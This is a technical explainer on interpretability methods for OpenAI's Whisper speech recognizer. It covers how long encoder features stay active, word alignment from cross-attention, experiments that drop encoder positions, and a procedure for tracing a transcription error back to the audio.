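A researcher could test this directly by encoding two padded clips of equal length, swapping the vectors at their padded positions, and running the decoder on each. If both transcripts stay the same, the decoder didn't need anything specific to either recording from those vectors. The researcher could also delete the padded vectors after encoding and compare the result with a clip encoded without padding, which would show how much of the damage occurs in the encoder and how much in the decoder.

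## Measuring how long a single feature stays active

Comparing whole vectors can show that a position changed, but not what information changed. A single feature is easier to interpret. If a feature is active whenever somebody says *m*, an engineer can plot its activation over the recording and compare it with the timing of each *m*. The plot shows how long the feature stays active, but not which part of the audio activated it.

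### Four numbers from one series

A researcher runs the encoder on a clip and records the feature's activation at every position that contains audio. The start and end of each sound come from hand labels or from a forced aligner, a program that matches a known transcript to the recording. Here is an invented series for an *m* that lasts from 2.99 to 3.08 s:

| Position | 148 | 149 | 150 | 151 | 152 | 153 | 154 | 155 | 156 |
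|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time (s) | 2.96 | 2.98 | 3.00 | 3.02 | 3.04 | 3.06 | 3.08 | 3.10 | 3.12 |
| Activation | 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 |

If every value above zero counts, the activation span is seven positions (149 to 155), or 140 ms. With a threshold of 0.5, it shrinks to four positions, or 80 ms, so a span is hard to interpret unless its threshold is also given.

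The width at half maximum is measured at half the peak value, here 1.0, instead of at a chosen threshold. With linear interpolation between positions, the activation rises through 1.0 at position 150.75 and falls through it at 153.75, so the width is three positions, or 60 ms.

The peak comes 3.04 − 2.99 = 0.05 s after the sound starts. The first non-zero value, at position 149, comes 10 ms before the *m* starts. The convolutions can explain this without attention to later audio, because they give position 149 the audio up to about 3.012 s, which includes the first 22 ms of the *m*. They wouldn't explain a feature that became active 100 ms early.

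If the clip lasts 2 seconds (100 positions) and contains no other *m*, 7% of its positions are active. Including the padding would make it 7 out of 1,500, or 0.5%.

Some of a span's length comes from overlapping input. A 1 ms click falls within the 65 ms input of three or four positions, so a perfectly local click feature can have a span of 60 to 80 ms. *Explainable Disentanglement on Discrete Speech Representations for Noise-Robust ASR* (2025) reports that English phonemes last 80 to 120 ms and average about 100 ms. A 100 ms sound lasts for five positions but overlaps the input of eight or nine. A phoneme feature may therefore span five to nine positions without any contribution from attention.

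### Speech sounds in Whisper tiny

EllenaR ran 10,000 two-second clips through unmodified Whisper tiny and found the clips that activated each feature most. She then amplified the audio around each peak and listened. She matched 37 of the first 50 neurons in the third layer to speech sounds such as *m*, *w* and *th*, two to noise and one to a microphone turning on. The other ten got no label. Sparse autoencoders trained on the third and fourth layers gave her features for sounds such as *l*, *n* and *r*. (Her post calls these layers blocks 2 and 3, because OpenAI's code counts from 0.)

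Two of her examples from the fourth layer are neurons for whole words, one for "said" and one for "way" or "wait". At 100 ms per phoneme, "said" takes about 300 ms. A neuron that responds to "said" but not to "sad" or "set" must use more audio than the convolutions supply to one position. EllenaR's post doesn't show whether similar words also activate the "said" neuron.

Some neurons responded to several sounds. The highest activations of neuron 1 in the third layer seemed to come from a single phoneme, but *sh*, *ch* and *j* were all audible across the full range of activations. Neuron 3 responded to both a hard *c* and a *g*. Lowering the activation threshold can therefore join two different sounds into one span.

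*Feature Discovery in Audio Models* (Sadov, 2024) repeated the neuron analysis and found the same sounds at the peaks. It also reported small negative values, between −0.15 and −0.17, on both sides of strong positive peaks, and presented them as evidence that the neurons don't encode phonemes linearly. A simpler explanation is the neurons' activation function, GELU. Its lowest output is about −0.17, for an input of about −0.75, and its output returns to almost zero for much lower inputs. If the inputs at five successive positions are −4, −0.75, 3, −0.75 and −4, the outputs are about 0, −0.17, 3, −0.17 and 0. The dips may therefore be the edges of the peak, and a span based on absolute values would include them.

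Neither post measured how long features stay active, and EllenaR's listening method favours interpretations based on short sounds. Her clips last only 2 seconds, and the amplification draws attention to the peak. If a feature tracked a speaker's accent but happened to peak on an *r*, a listener would probably label it *r*. Playing each peak with 0.2, 1 and 5 seconds of surrounding audio would show how much the label depends on the excerpt's length.

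### Frames and clips in Whisper-small

Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026), in *AudioSAE*, trained sparse autoencoders on all 12 encoder layers of unmodified Whisper-small, using about 2,800 hours of speech, music and other sounds. They did the same for HuBERT-base. Each autoencoder has 6,144 features, with an average of 50 active at each position. *AudioSAE* also uses the features to reduce hallucinations, as does *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026).

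A feature's frame-level frequency is the share of all positions where it is active, and its clip-level frequency is the share of clips where it is active at least once. In layers 6 and 7, clip-level frequencies ranged from 0 to 1, while frame-level frequencies rarely exceeded 0.5 and were mostly below 0.1.

The autoencoder's settings nearly guarantee the low frame-level frequencies, so we can learn little about Whisper from them. If 50 features are active at an average position, at most 500 can be active at a tenth or more of all positions. At least 5,644 features, or 92%, must therefore have frequencies below 0.1, whatever Whisper has learned.

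Together, the two frequencies show how often a feature is active within the clips where it occurs. If all clips last 10 seconds and a feature is active in 80% of them and at 2% of all positions, it is active at an average of 2.5% of positions in those clips. That is 12 or 13 positions per clip, which could be one run of 250 ms or several shorter runs on separate phonemes. Distinguishing these cases requires the run lengths, which nobody seems to have published for a Whisper encoder.

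Aparin and colleagues also counted speech-specific features. At clip level, their share peaked at about 13% in the middle layers and dropped to a few per cent by layer 7. At frame level, it rose from about 2% in layer 6 to 3.5% in layer 7. They suggest that some layers encode speech more locally than others.

The counting rule weakens this conclusion. A feature counted as speech-specific at frame level only if its frequency in speech exceeded its frequency in music and in other sounds by at least 4 percentage points. A feature active at 3% of speech positions and never in music or noise would not qualify. The count therefore leaves out many of the features with the briefest activity, including any feature for a single uncommon phoneme.

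Their phoneme test is better evidence of content locality. They used a forced aligner on 1,000 recordings of read English from LibriTTS and gave a feature a phoneme label if that phoneme filled more than half of the feature's active positions. On another 1,000 recordings, they counted a position as correct if at least one active feature had the right label. Whisper-small's last layer scored 0.92 and HuBERT's 0.89. A feature that was always active 100 ms late would mostly overlap the next phoneme and fail to get the right label, so many features must be active at about the right time.

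The scoring is lenient, though. If 50 active features had labels drawn at random from 39 phonemes, at least one label would be right 73% of the time. Aparin and colleagues also applied an activation threshold, which should lower that figure, but a score for the single strongest feature would be easier to interpret.

Their autoencoder can also make an activation span depend on distant audio. In their feature stability tests, it kept the 50 × *n* strongest activations across a clip of *n* positions, regardless of where they fell. A passage with many strong activations could therefore push a weak one elsewhere below the cutoff and shorten its span, even if the encoder's vector there stayed the same. Measuring spans with a fixed threshold, or from the activation values before the cutoff is applied, would avoid this.

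Aparin and colleagues took the clips with a feature's highest activations, cut 1-second pieces of spectrogram around active positions, and averaged them. The average should have most of its energy after the centre if the feature detects the start of speech, and before the centre if it detects the end. They found such features in several layers of both models, although their published example comes from layer 11 of HuBERT. The average can also reveal a lag without any labels, but it covers only half a second on either side of the centre.

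They also generated feature descriptions automatically. They joined the audio from a feature's active positions into 2-second clips, captioned the clips with an audio captioning model, and combined the captions with a language model. Joining the positions removes the surrounding audio and the original timing. For a feature that responds to the vowel "A", the joined audio contains many people making that sound in turn, which the captioning model may describe as a conversation. The method described a feature active on "ba" as "a man is speaking".

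### Features for lasting properties

Phonemes and clicks last a fraction of a second, but a voice or a background hum can last for the whole clip. *Beyond Transcription* (2025) cites studies that found information about noise, speaker identity and emotion in the Whisper encoder's vectors. Sadov trained an autoencoder on a middle layer of a Whisper encoder and found features for sirens, bells, outdoor noise, laughter and coughing.

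A feature can have short spans even if it represents a lasting property. A feature for a speaker's sex might be active only during vowels and other sounds that carry pitch. Its spans would then be around 100 ms, but they would recur for as long as the person spoke. Measuring the gaps between spans, or joining spans less than 200 ms apart, would distinguish this feature from one for a particular vowel.

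Aparin and colleagues could classify a speaker's gender, or tell clean from noisy speech, with about 10 to 150 of their features. Classifying accents and emotions took 500 to 3,000. For clip-level work, they keep only a feature's highest activation in each clip, so a feature active for 20 ms looks the same as one active throughout.

*Generation-Step-Aware Framework for Cross-Modal Representation and Control in Multilingual Speech-Text Models* (2026) looks for language-specific neurons at the 1st, 6th and 11th steps of generating text. These steps are positions in the transcript, not times in the audio, so they don't measure how long an encoder feature stays active.

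An autoencoder could also learn how long each feature should last. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) does this for language models by giving feature j a running state:

h_j(t) = λ_j · h_j(t − 1) + (1 − λ_j) · a_j(t)

Here a_j(t) is the feature's activation at step t, and λ_j is a number learned for that feature. Once the activation stops, the state halves every ln 0.5 / ln λ_j steps. At Whisper's 20 ms steps, this half-life would be about 130 ms for λ_j = 0.9 and 1.4 seconds for λ_j = 0.99. The state only carries earlier activity forward, whereas Whisper's encoder can also use later audio.

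### Where a feature peaks and what causes it

A feature that peaks at 3.0 s may be responding to sound at a different time. In Whisper large-v3, Sadov found one feature that was active in the silence before speech and another that was active in gaps between words where one would expect a comma. More than about 30 ms before the first word, the convolutions cover only silence. If the first feature really distinguishes silence before speech from other silence, it must depend on later audio, presumably through attention. Sadov identified this feature from its strongest activations, so it would be useful to check how often it is active in other silences.

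Multiplying the comma feature by 100 added many commas to a transcript. This shows that the feature affects the output, but it doesn't show what in the audio activates the feature.

In other speech encoders, the cause can be one phoneme away. Choi, Yeo and colleagues (2026) studied the large versions of wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM in *Self-Supervised Speech Models Encode Phonetic Context via Position-dependent Orthogonal Subspaces*. They took the vector at the centre of each phone and computed a direction for voicing (vibration of the vocal cords) by subtracting the average vector for unvoiced phones from the average for voiced ones. They computed a second direction the same way, but grouped the vectors by whether the previous phone was voiced.

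A single vector contained information about the previous, current and next phones, in nearly perpendicular directions. In WavLM, which showed the clearest pattern, the vector contained hardly any information about phones two positions away. If an autoencoder learned "the previous phone was voiced" as a feature, that feature would be active during the phone after the voiced one, perhaps 100 ms after its cause. Someone who listened to the audio at the feature's peak would hear that later phone instead of the one that caused it.

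Aparin and colleagues saw possible signs of such delays when they compared their features with the brain activity of 19 people listening to audiobooks. Some features matched the brain's response with almost no delay, although the brain needs time to process a sound. They point out that the encoders can use audio from before and after each position, so a feature may become active only at the end of a sound or word.

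### Silencing the surroundings and reading the feature again

To find the cause, a researcher can apply the truncation method to one feature instead of the whole vector:

1. Find the feature's peak and record its activation.
2. In the finished spectrogram, silence everything more than 100 ms from the peak without moving the remaining audio. Run the encoder and read the feature at the same position.
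3. Restore the clip, silence only the 100 ms on either side of the peak, and read the feature again.
4. Repeat with wider windows, and with the earlier and later audio silenced separately.

The table shows invented results for three features that all peak at 3.0 s.

| Feature | Original clip | Only 2.9 to 3.1 s kept | Only 2.9 to 3.1 s silenced |
|---|---|---|---|
| The current sound is *m* | 2.0 | 1.9 | 0.1 |
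| The previous sound was a vowel | 2.0 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| The speaker is a woman | 2.0 | 0.9 | 1.7 |

The *m* feature depends on the sound at its peak. The vowel feature barely changes when the sound at its own peak is missing, so its cause lies outside the 200 ms. The feature for the speaker's sex can use sound inside or outside the 200 ms, and no single moment causes it.

Replacing the surrounding audio with silence can also create activity, because speech then starts suddenly in the middle of the window. That would activate a feature for speech after a pause, whatever the speaker was saying. Using other speech instead of silence avoids this.

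Keshishian, Norman-Haignere and Mesgarani, in *Understanding Adaptive, Multiscale Temporal Integration In Deep Speech Recognition Systems* (2021), used such replacements on DeepSpeech2, an older recogniser that they trained on audiobooks. They cut speech into segments of 20 ms to 2.48 s and, for each length, joined 6,184 segments in two random orders, so that each segment had different neighbours in each order. They measured how well each unit's responses to the same segments correlated between the two orders.

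If a segment is long enough to contain all the audio a unit depends on, the neighbours make no difference and the correlation reaches 1. Keshishian and colleagues defined the unit's integration window as the shortest segment that gave a correlation of 0.75. Error tracing would need a higher threshold, because at 0.75 a quarter of the variation in the unit's response still comes from the neighbours, assuming the effects of the segment and its neighbours add together.

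The method should work on Whisper's features if each segment stays at the same position in a full 30-second window and the spectrogram's floor stays fixed.

### Longer time windows in deeper layers

How much audio a feature reflects probably depends on its layer. Shimizu, Antonello and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Interpretable embeddings of speech explain and enhance the brain encoding performance*, using the last vector of each 30-second window from the unmodified encoder of the first large Whisper model. Their brain data came from electrodes in nine epilepsy patients who listened to 30 minutes of a podcast.

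They used these vectors to predict brain activity, and did the same with spectrograms of the last 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5 seconds. They then calculated how much of the variation in brain activity the two sources explained in common:

R²(shared) = R²(Whisper) + R²(spectrogram) − R²(both together)

For example, if Whisper explains 6% of the variation, the spectrogram 4% and both together 7%, their overlap is 3%. The overlap with the 0.05-second spectrogram fell steadily with each layer, while the part explained only by longer spectrograms grew. With the 0.5-second spectrogram, the total overlap rose until about layer 16 of 32 in the superior temporal gyrus, a region that processes speech, but fell in Heschl's gyrus, which responds to finer acoustic detail.

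A second test left out the brain data and used the vectors to predict the last half-second of the spectrogram. Before the first layer, the vector predicted the most recent sound accurately. Vectors from deeper layers predicted that sound less accurately but covered more of the half-second. This test gives more direct evidence about Whisper because the brain's use of context cannot affect the result.

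Both tests are correlational, as Shimizu and colleagues stress, and they cover at most half a second of earlier audio. They also measure whole vectors, so a deep layer may still contain individual features that depend on very little audio.

Other studies of Whisper suggest that larger units of speech become easier to read in deeper layers. *What do Speech Foundation Models Learn?* (2025) reports that phonetic content peaks in an intermediate layer, while word content keeps rising to the last. Shams, Gessinger and Carson-Berndsen (2024) report in *Uncovering Syllable Constituents in the Self-Attention-Based Speech Representations of Whisper* that information about the parts of a syllable appears in earlier layers. They removed attention heads and found that this information depends mostly on timing information in specific heads rather than on identifying the vowel.

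Keshishian and colleagues measured the integration window of individual units in DeepSpeech2. The median rose from 58 ms in the first layer to 592 ms in the last recurrent layer. In an untrained copy, the medians for all five recurrent layers were between 167 and 204 ms, so training produced most of the increase.

They also sped up and slowed down the speech. In the early layers, the windows kept the same length in milliseconds, but from about the middle of the network they stretched and shrank with the phonemes and words. If Whisper's deeper features behave the same way, a window measured on fast speech will be too short for a slow speaker.

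## Finding the encoder positions behind a transcribed word

The tests so far start from an encoder position and identify the sound that influenced it. Someone checking a transcript starts from a word and needs to know which of the 1,500 positions the decoder used to write it. The quickest way is to read the decoder's cross-attention weights. A more direct way is to change the vectors at some positions and check whether the word disappears.

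### From attention weights to word times

For a whole transcript, a cross-attention head's weights form a matrix with one row per token and one column per encoder position. Whisper medium has 24 decoder layers with 16 heads each, so each transcript produces 384 matrices, most of which do not resemble an alignment.

Yeh, Meng and Tang (2025), in *Whisper Has an Internal Word Aligner*, choose heads with a score that needs no reference alignment:

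s(A) = Σ_k ‖row k‖ + Σ_t ‖column t‖

Here ‖ ‖ is the length of a row or column, the square root of the sum of its squared weights. A row with all its weight on one position has length 1, while a row spread evenly over 100 positions has length 0.1, so concentrated heads score higher. Heads also score higher on the columns when they send different tokens to different positions. Two tokens with all their weight on separate positions add 1 + 1 = 2 to the sum of column lengths, but only √2, or about 1.41, if they share a position. Yeh and colleagues score the heads separately for each recording and average the top ten.

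The averaged matrix can still contain stray weights, so picking the strongest token at each position might put the words in the wrong order. Dynamic time warping (DTW) avoids this by finding the best path from the first token at the first position to the last token at the last position without moving backwards in the text or in time. Yeh and colleagues first divide each column by its norm, which gives a weight c(i, j) for token i at position j. They then fill in a table of running totals, where each cell is the lowest total among the cells above it, to its left, and diagonally above and to the left, minus c(i, j).

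Lower totals are better. In this invented example, each cell holds the weight c, followed by the running total in brackets.

| Token | Position 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hot | 1.0 (−1.0) | 1.0 (−2.0) | 0.6 (−2.6) | 0 (−2.6) | 0 (−2.6) | 0.8 (−3.4) |
| questions | 0 (−1.0) | 0 (−2.0) | 0.8 (−3.4) | 1.0 (−4.4) | 0.6 (−5.0) | 0 (−5.0) |
| while | 0 (−1.0) | 0 (−2.0) | 0 (−3.4) | 0 (−4.4) | 0.8 (−5.8) | 0.6 (−6.4) |

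Tracing the −6.4 in the bottom corner back through the cells that produced it gives a path with "hot" at positions 1 to 3, "questions" at 3 to 5, and "while" at 5 and 6. Neighbouring words share a position where their attention overlaps. At position 6, "hot" has the strongest weight, but the path can't return to "hot" after "questions", so that position goes to "while".

### How accurate the word times are

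Yeh and colleagues tested the unmodified Whisper medium on read sentences from TIMIT, audiobooks from LibriSpeech dev-clean, and headset recordings of meetings from the AMI corpus. They counted a word as correct only if Whisper had recognised it and its predicted end time was within the tolerance. Each cell in the table gives F1 at a tolerance of 50 ms and then 100 ms, or 2.5 and 5 encoder positions. F1 combines the share of predicted word ends that were right with the share of real word ends that the method found.

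| Heads | Text units | TIMIT (%) | LibriSpeech (%) | AMI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's fixed default set | word pieces | 41.2 / 67.1 | 39.8 / 66.6 | 28.5 / 54.6 |
| Upper half of the layers, averaged | word pieces | 64.0 / 87.6 | 62.5 / 87.3 | 47.1 / 67.8 |
| Ten heads chosen by the score | characters | 80.7 / 94.7 | 80.6 / 93.4 | 61.9 / 77.4 |
| Best single head | word pieces | 76.0 / 93.4 | 69.6 / 89.6 | 67.1 / 79.8 |
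| Best single head | characters | 90.4 / 96.3 | 85.4 / 95.4 | 75.2 / 83.1 |

OpenAI's current default method for Whisper's built-in word times did much worse than its earlier one, which averaged the upper half of the layers.

The best single head's score is an upper limit, because Yeh and colleagues picked the head for each recording by comparing all 384 heads with the correct answers. A short sentence has few word ends, so some of that head's lead is probably luck. Its AMI result with characters at 100 ms is also uncertain, because another table in the paper gives it as 79.8, the same as the figure for word pieces.

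The character results come from letting Whisper write its transcript as usual, then running the decoder again on the same text spelled out letter by letter. "She had your dark suit" goes from 5 tokens to 22, counting spaces. Spelling out the text raised the best head's F1 at 50 ms by 14.4 points on TIMIT, 15.8 on LibriSpeech and 8.1 on AMI. The gains at 100 ms were under 6 points.

The paper doesn't report results for the score-chosen heads with ordinary word pieces, so it's unclear how much of their 39.5-point lead over the default on TIMIT comes from spelling words out in characters. The choice of heads clearly matters, since averaging all 384 heads with characters gave an F1 of only 42.4% on TIMIT.

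A concentrated head isn't necessarily accurate. The highest-scoring head reached 35.2% on TIMIT and was not the best head for any recording. It may concentrate on the wrong moment, such as the start of the next word. Averaging ten heads reduces this problem.

Only TIMIT has human-made boundaries; the reference times for the other two datasets come from conventional forced aligners. One such aligner scored 91.0% at 50 ms and 98.0% at 100 ms on TIMIT, so some of the apparent errors on the other two datasets may be mistakes in the reference times.

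The F1 scores also don't measure word starts, which are harder to place when there are pauses. In *CrisperWhisper*, Wagner, Thallinger and Zusag (2024) point out that most Whisper tokens include the space before the word. A pause therefore has no token of its own, and DTW adds it to the start of the next word. They gave spaces separate tokens and fine-tuned large-v2 to use them. DTW then made pauses too long, so they split up to 160 ms of each gap evenly between the neighbouring words and counted only longer gaps as real pauses.

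### Attention weight and the decoder's output

A high F1 means that some heads attend to the moment when the speaker said the word. In the informal test, when inserted pauses shifted a sentence to a new time, cross-attention shifted with it. But the decoder may also depend on other positions, and a high weight on a small value vector has little effect.

In *Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models*, Papi, Fucci and colleagues (2025) measured the difference by setting a random selection of encoder vectors to zero and recording how much the probabilities for each output token changed. They repeated this 20,000 times and gave the highest scores to the positions whose removal changed the probabilities most. They scored the input spectrogram in a similar way.

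For the paper's English-only recogniser, cross-attention averaged over all heads and layers had a correlation of 0.752 with the relevance scores for encoder vectors and 0.577 with those for the input. The paper treats these correlations as the share of relevance that attention captures. The usual measure of shared variation is the square of the correlation, which gives about 57% and 33%, so the "half" in the paper's title overstates the share for the input.

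Papi and colleagues attribute the gap between the two correlations to the encoder mixing information between positions. Some of the gap could also come from the scoring, because the input procedure works on patches of time and frequency and has to reduce them to one value per position. Their models aren't Whisper and have convolutions inside every encoder layer, so the amount of mixing may be quite different in Whisper.

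Whisper medium shows a hint of the same problem. Yeh and colleagues also aligned words by how sensitive each token's score was to each encoder vector. This method scored 63.2% at 50 ms on TIMIT, well below the ten chosen heads. The decoder may be responding to positions outside the word, but noisy sensitivities or the test's use of word pieces could also explain the lower score.

### Replacing the vectors under a word

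EllenaR took the final encoder output of the unmodified Whisper tiny for her *Hot Ones* clip and replaced a run of vectors with those from an input containing only padding. The decoder then transcribed the result.

Replacing the first 50 positions, or 1 second, removed the first two words, "hot ones", and left the rest of the sentence intact. She then replaced 25 positions from 150 onwards, which cover 3.0 to 3.5 s. According to her post, this removed "hot questions". Her printed transcript shows that "answer" disappeared too:

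| Positions replaced | Transcript |
|---|---|
| none | hot ones. The show where celebrities answer hot questions while feeding even hotter wings. |
| first 50 | The show where celebrities answer hot questions while feeding even hotter wings. |
| 25, from 150 | hot ones. The show where celebrities while feeding even hotter wings. |

"Answer hot questions" has about 15 phonemes. At an average of 100 ms each, they would take 1.5 seconds, and even at twice that speed they wouldn't fit into half a second. At least one word must therefore have disappeared even though some of its positions were untouched, so her heading's claim that words can be removed "precisely" is a little too strong.

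The experiment shows that the decoder needed those positions to write those words. If the rest of the window had held a usable second copy of "questions", the decoder should still have written the word. This is evidence against the idea that the encoder moves words to a distant part of the window, although it comes from one clip and the smallest model.

EllenaR also concludes that the decoder uses only limited context from the other positions. The test can't establish that, because she never checked whether the vectors at 3.0 to 3.5 s were enough to produce the words. The test also doesn't show where the information in those vectors came from. The vector at 3.2 s could combine sound from 2 s and 5 s, and replacing it would remove both.

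The choice of replacement vectors may also affect the result. They come from an input with no speech to set the spectrogram's floor, so they may differ from the vectors Whisper produces for a pause in this clip. They could also signal silence to the decoder instead of only removing information. Repeating the test with vectors from a real pause, and with vectors from another speaker's words, would show whether the choice matters.

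### Testing whether a word's positions are enough

The reverse of EllenaR's test is still missing. It would keep the vectors at the word's positions and replace all the others. Making the same two kinds of replacement in the audio before encoding would then separate what the decoder needs from what the encoder needs.

| Change | Result that would be informative |
|---|---|
| Replace the word's vectors | If the word disappears, the decoder needed those positions |
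| Keep only the word's vectors | If the word survives, those positions are enough for the decoder |
| Silence the word's sound, then encode | If the word disappears, the encoder needed that sound |
| Keep only the word's sound, then encode | If the word survives, that sound is enough |

The sound should stay at its original place in the window, with the spectrogram's floor held fixed.

The second test is hard to interpret if the decoder generates the whole transcript itself. With almost every encoder position replaced, it might stop early or write a different opening, and never reach the word. The researcher can avoid this by giving the decoder the original transcript up to the word and recording the probability it assigns to that word.

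Some of that probability comes from the text alone. When EllenaR gave Whisper tiny only padding and prompted the decoder with a word, the decoder's top predictions were words that often follow the prompt. "Questions" after "celebrities answer hot" might be fairly likely even without sound. The test therefore needs a baseline in which every vector is silent.

Suppose the probability of "questions" is 0.90 with all vectors intact and 0.05 with all of them replaced. The sound has then multiplied the probability by 18. If keeping only the word's positions gives 0.80, the comparison on a logarithmic scale is

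ln(0.80 / 0.05) / ln(0.90 / 0.05) = 2.77 / 2.89 = 0.96

The word's own positions supply 96% of the gain. If replacing only those positions leaves a probability of 0.10, the rest of the window supplies ln 2 / ln 18, or 24%. The two shares add up to more than 100% because some of the information is in both places. For a word made of several tokens, the researcher adds the logarithms for all its tokens.

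Testing whether the word's positions are sufficient requires replacing the encoder vectors at the other positions, not masking them in cross-attention. Masking would shift their attention weight onto the word's positions, which could make those positions look more sufficient than they are.

### Dropping half of the positions

If Whisper still transcribes a word after many of the word's encoder positions are removed, it may be hard to tell which positions the word came from. Several methods for speeding up Whisper remove positions from the whole window without retraining. Their results may be weaker evidence that positions are interchangeable than they first appear.

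Xu, Sharify and colleagues (2025), in *Early Attentive Sparsification Accelerates Neural Speech Transcription*, drop positions partway through the encoder. They rank each position t by the average attention it receives in the previous layer:

I(t) = (1 / HT) · Σ_h Σ_t′ w_h(t′, t)

Here H is the number of heads, T is the number of positions, and w_h(t′, t) is the weight that position t′ gives to position t in head h. They keep only the highest-ranked positions for all later layers and the decoder. They used 300 audiobook clips from LibriSpeech's clean validation set to search for the best layer at which to drop positions and the best share to drop.

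| Model | Original WER (%) | Layer | Positions dropped | New WER (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tiny | 6.27 | 2 | 50% | 6.08 |
| small | 3.06 | 1 | 60% | 3.19 |
| medium | 2.02 | 1 | 60% | 2.11 |
| large-v3 | 1.51 | 1 | 60% | 1.81 |
| large-v3-turbo | 1.67 | 2 | 60% | 2.49 |

The paper's main claim is that Whisper can lose 40 to 60% of its positions early in the encoder while keeping at least 99% of its accuracy. Accuracy here means 1 − WER, so when the WER is low, a large relative increase in errors barely changes it. For example, Turbo's accuracy fell from 98.3% to 97.5%, which means its WER rose by almost half, from 1.7% to 2.5%.

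Padding is the larger problem. LibriSpeech recordings average about seven or eight seconds, so speech fills only about 375 of the 1,500 positions in a padded window. Dropping 60% of the positions leaves 600, so if the ranking places speech above padding, the method could drop that many without removing any speech.

This explanation fits the results of a separate test, in which Xu and colleagues dropped positions at the last encoder layer, ranking them by attention across all layers. Medium's WER was 2.33% with 70% of positions dropped (450 left) and 39.13% with 80% dropped (300 left). Tiny's rose from 6.63% to 25.69% between the same two settings. WER therefore jumps roughly where the cuts must begin to reach the speech. The paper doesn't report which positions the method removed, but counting how many were speech and how many were padding would show whether the explanation is right.

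*Token Merging for Multilingual Speech Recognition* (Holyoak, 2026) has the same difficulty. Its method averages neighbouring pairs of positions whose attention keys are most similar, rather than dropping positions. With 40% fewer positions, Whisper medium's WER rose by an average of only 0.10 percentage points across 264 recordings each in English, French, German and Spanish. But 40% is 600 positions, and a 10-second recording has 1,000 positions of padding, which are probably very similar to one another. The study doesn't report how many merges involve speech.

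*Stride-k Subsampling* gives better evidence because it keeps every second, third or fourth position regardless of content, so speech and silence lose the same share of positions. The table shows WER on LibriTTS when subsampling comes after the last encoder layer.

| Positions kept | medium WER (%) | large WER (%) |
|---|---|---|
| all | 4.61 | 4.31 |
| every 2nd | 4.70 | 4.30 |
| every 3rd | 4.94 | 4.69 |
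| every 4th | 5.54 | 5.47 |

Half of the speech positions in these models' output are therefore nearly redundant. Tiny depended on them more, and its WER rose from 8.86% to 16.57% when only every fourth position was kept. Removing positions before the encoder layers raised the WER more. According to the paper's abstract, keeping every second position there preserves the WER, but tiny's rose from 8.86% to 21.23%.

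These results could mean that neighbouring vectors hold much the same information, or that attention has spread the information more widely. *Stride-k Subsampling* found that the similarity between encoder output vectors fell over the first two positions of distance, then stayed about level out to five. The paper suggests that attention redistributes redundancy over a local neighbourhood, though five positions span only 100 ms, about the length of one phoneme.

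Random dropping helps to choose between the two explanations. When Xu and colleagues randomly dropped half of medium's final positions, its WER rose from 2.02% to 3.31%. Keeping every second position raised WER by only 0.09 points, though on a different dataset. Regular dropping never removes two neighbouring positions, whereas random dropping leaves about six gaps of 100 ms or more in a 7.5-second recording, long enough to lose whole phonemes. Those gaps shouldn't matter much if the information were spread over the whole sentence.

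Removing positions can also prevent the decoder from stopping at the right point, which may explain some of the extra errors. With 90% of positions dropped at a middle layer, turbo repeated "his managerial position" over and over. Still, information is most likely shared between close neighbours and not moved far away. EllenaR's result also supports this, since a continuous half-second gap removed whole words.

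A researcher could test for movement directly by removing all the positions of one word, either after the first encoder layer or after the last. If the word is still transcribed after the late removal but not after the early one, the layers in between must have copied information about it to other positions.

### How much margin to add

Anyone who wants to keep all the positions behind an aligned word can use the measured tolerances to set a margin. With the ten chosen heads and characters, Yeh and colleagues got an F1 of 94.7% on TIMIT and 93.4% on LibriSpeech with a 100 ms tolerance, against about 81% on both with 50 ms. So 100 ms, or five positions, is a reasonable allowance for alignment error in read speech. Each position also takes in sound from about 32 ms on either side of its centre, which adds two positions to the margin after rounding up.

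Because the tests scored only word ends, the safest starting point is the end of the previous word:

- first position = end of the previous word − 7 positions
- last position = end of this word + 7 positions

If the previous word ends at 3.00 s (position 150) and the current word ends at 3.42 s (position 171), the range is 143 to 178, or 2.86 to 3.56 s. This range includes any pause between the words. For the first word in a recording, the range should start at position 0.

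If about 5 or 6% of word ends miss the 100 ms tolerance, at most 10 to 13% of words will miss it at the start or the end. With OpenAI's default heads, about a third of word ends miss it, and changing the heads works better than widening the margin. In Wagner and colleagues' test on 200 synthetic recordings with pauses, large-v2 with OpenAI's alignment method reached an F1 of only 74.7% when both the start and end had to be within 200 ms.

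Much of the shortfall in the AMI result of 77.4% may come from recognition errors rather than timing, because F1 also counts misrecognised words as misses. Wagner and colleagues measured a WER of 16.82% for large-v2 on AMI's headset recordings. If medium makes a similar number of errors, its F1 would be somewhere in the 80s even with perfect timing. Meetings may therefore not need a much wider margin for correctly recognised words.

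A wide margin suits a test that keeps only the word's positions, because leaving out relevant positions would make the rest look insufficient. It is a poor choice for a test that removes the word, because seven extra positions on each side add 280 ms in total and could include most of a short neighbouring word. A removal test should therefore start from the aligned boundaries and widen them gradually.

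All of these tolerances come from words that Whisper got right. Nobody measured how far the alignment drifts when the decoder writes a word the speaker didn't say, because such a word has no correct end time in the reference. The correctly transcribed words on either side are probably a better guide to the wrong word's position than its own attention.

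## Tracing a transcription error to a moment of audio

Aligning a wrong word gives a range of encoder positions that the decoder probably attended to when it wrote the word. But the speech in that range may be clear, and the error may come from a noise two seconds earlier or from the text Whisper had already written. To find the cause, an engineer has to change the audio, change the vectors, and check each result against a control. Nobody seems to have published a full trace of this kind for Whisper, so the procedure below combines tests that researchers have run separately.

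### The procedure

1. Align the wrong word. Then give the decoder the correct transcript and align the right word in its place. If the two ranges differ, use one that covers both, since alignment is untested on wrong words.
2. Add seven positions on each side for alignment error and the width of the convolutions. Around that range, mark a wider search window for the effective context. Whisper's is unknown, so HuBERT's 2 seconds on each side is a reasonable starting value.
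3. Replace the audio in the narrow range with a clean version of the same speech and run Whisper again. If the right word doesn't return, widen the replacement towards the edges of the search window.
4. Make the same replacement in a control window that is just as long and about as noisy, but lies outside the search window.
5. Go back to the original audio and insert the encoder's final vectors from the clean recording at the word's positions. Compare the result with step 3.
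6. Compare features between the two recordings, but only at positions that the earlier steps have tied to the error.

The decoder should get the same text before the word in every run, so that the engineer always compares the same sentence.

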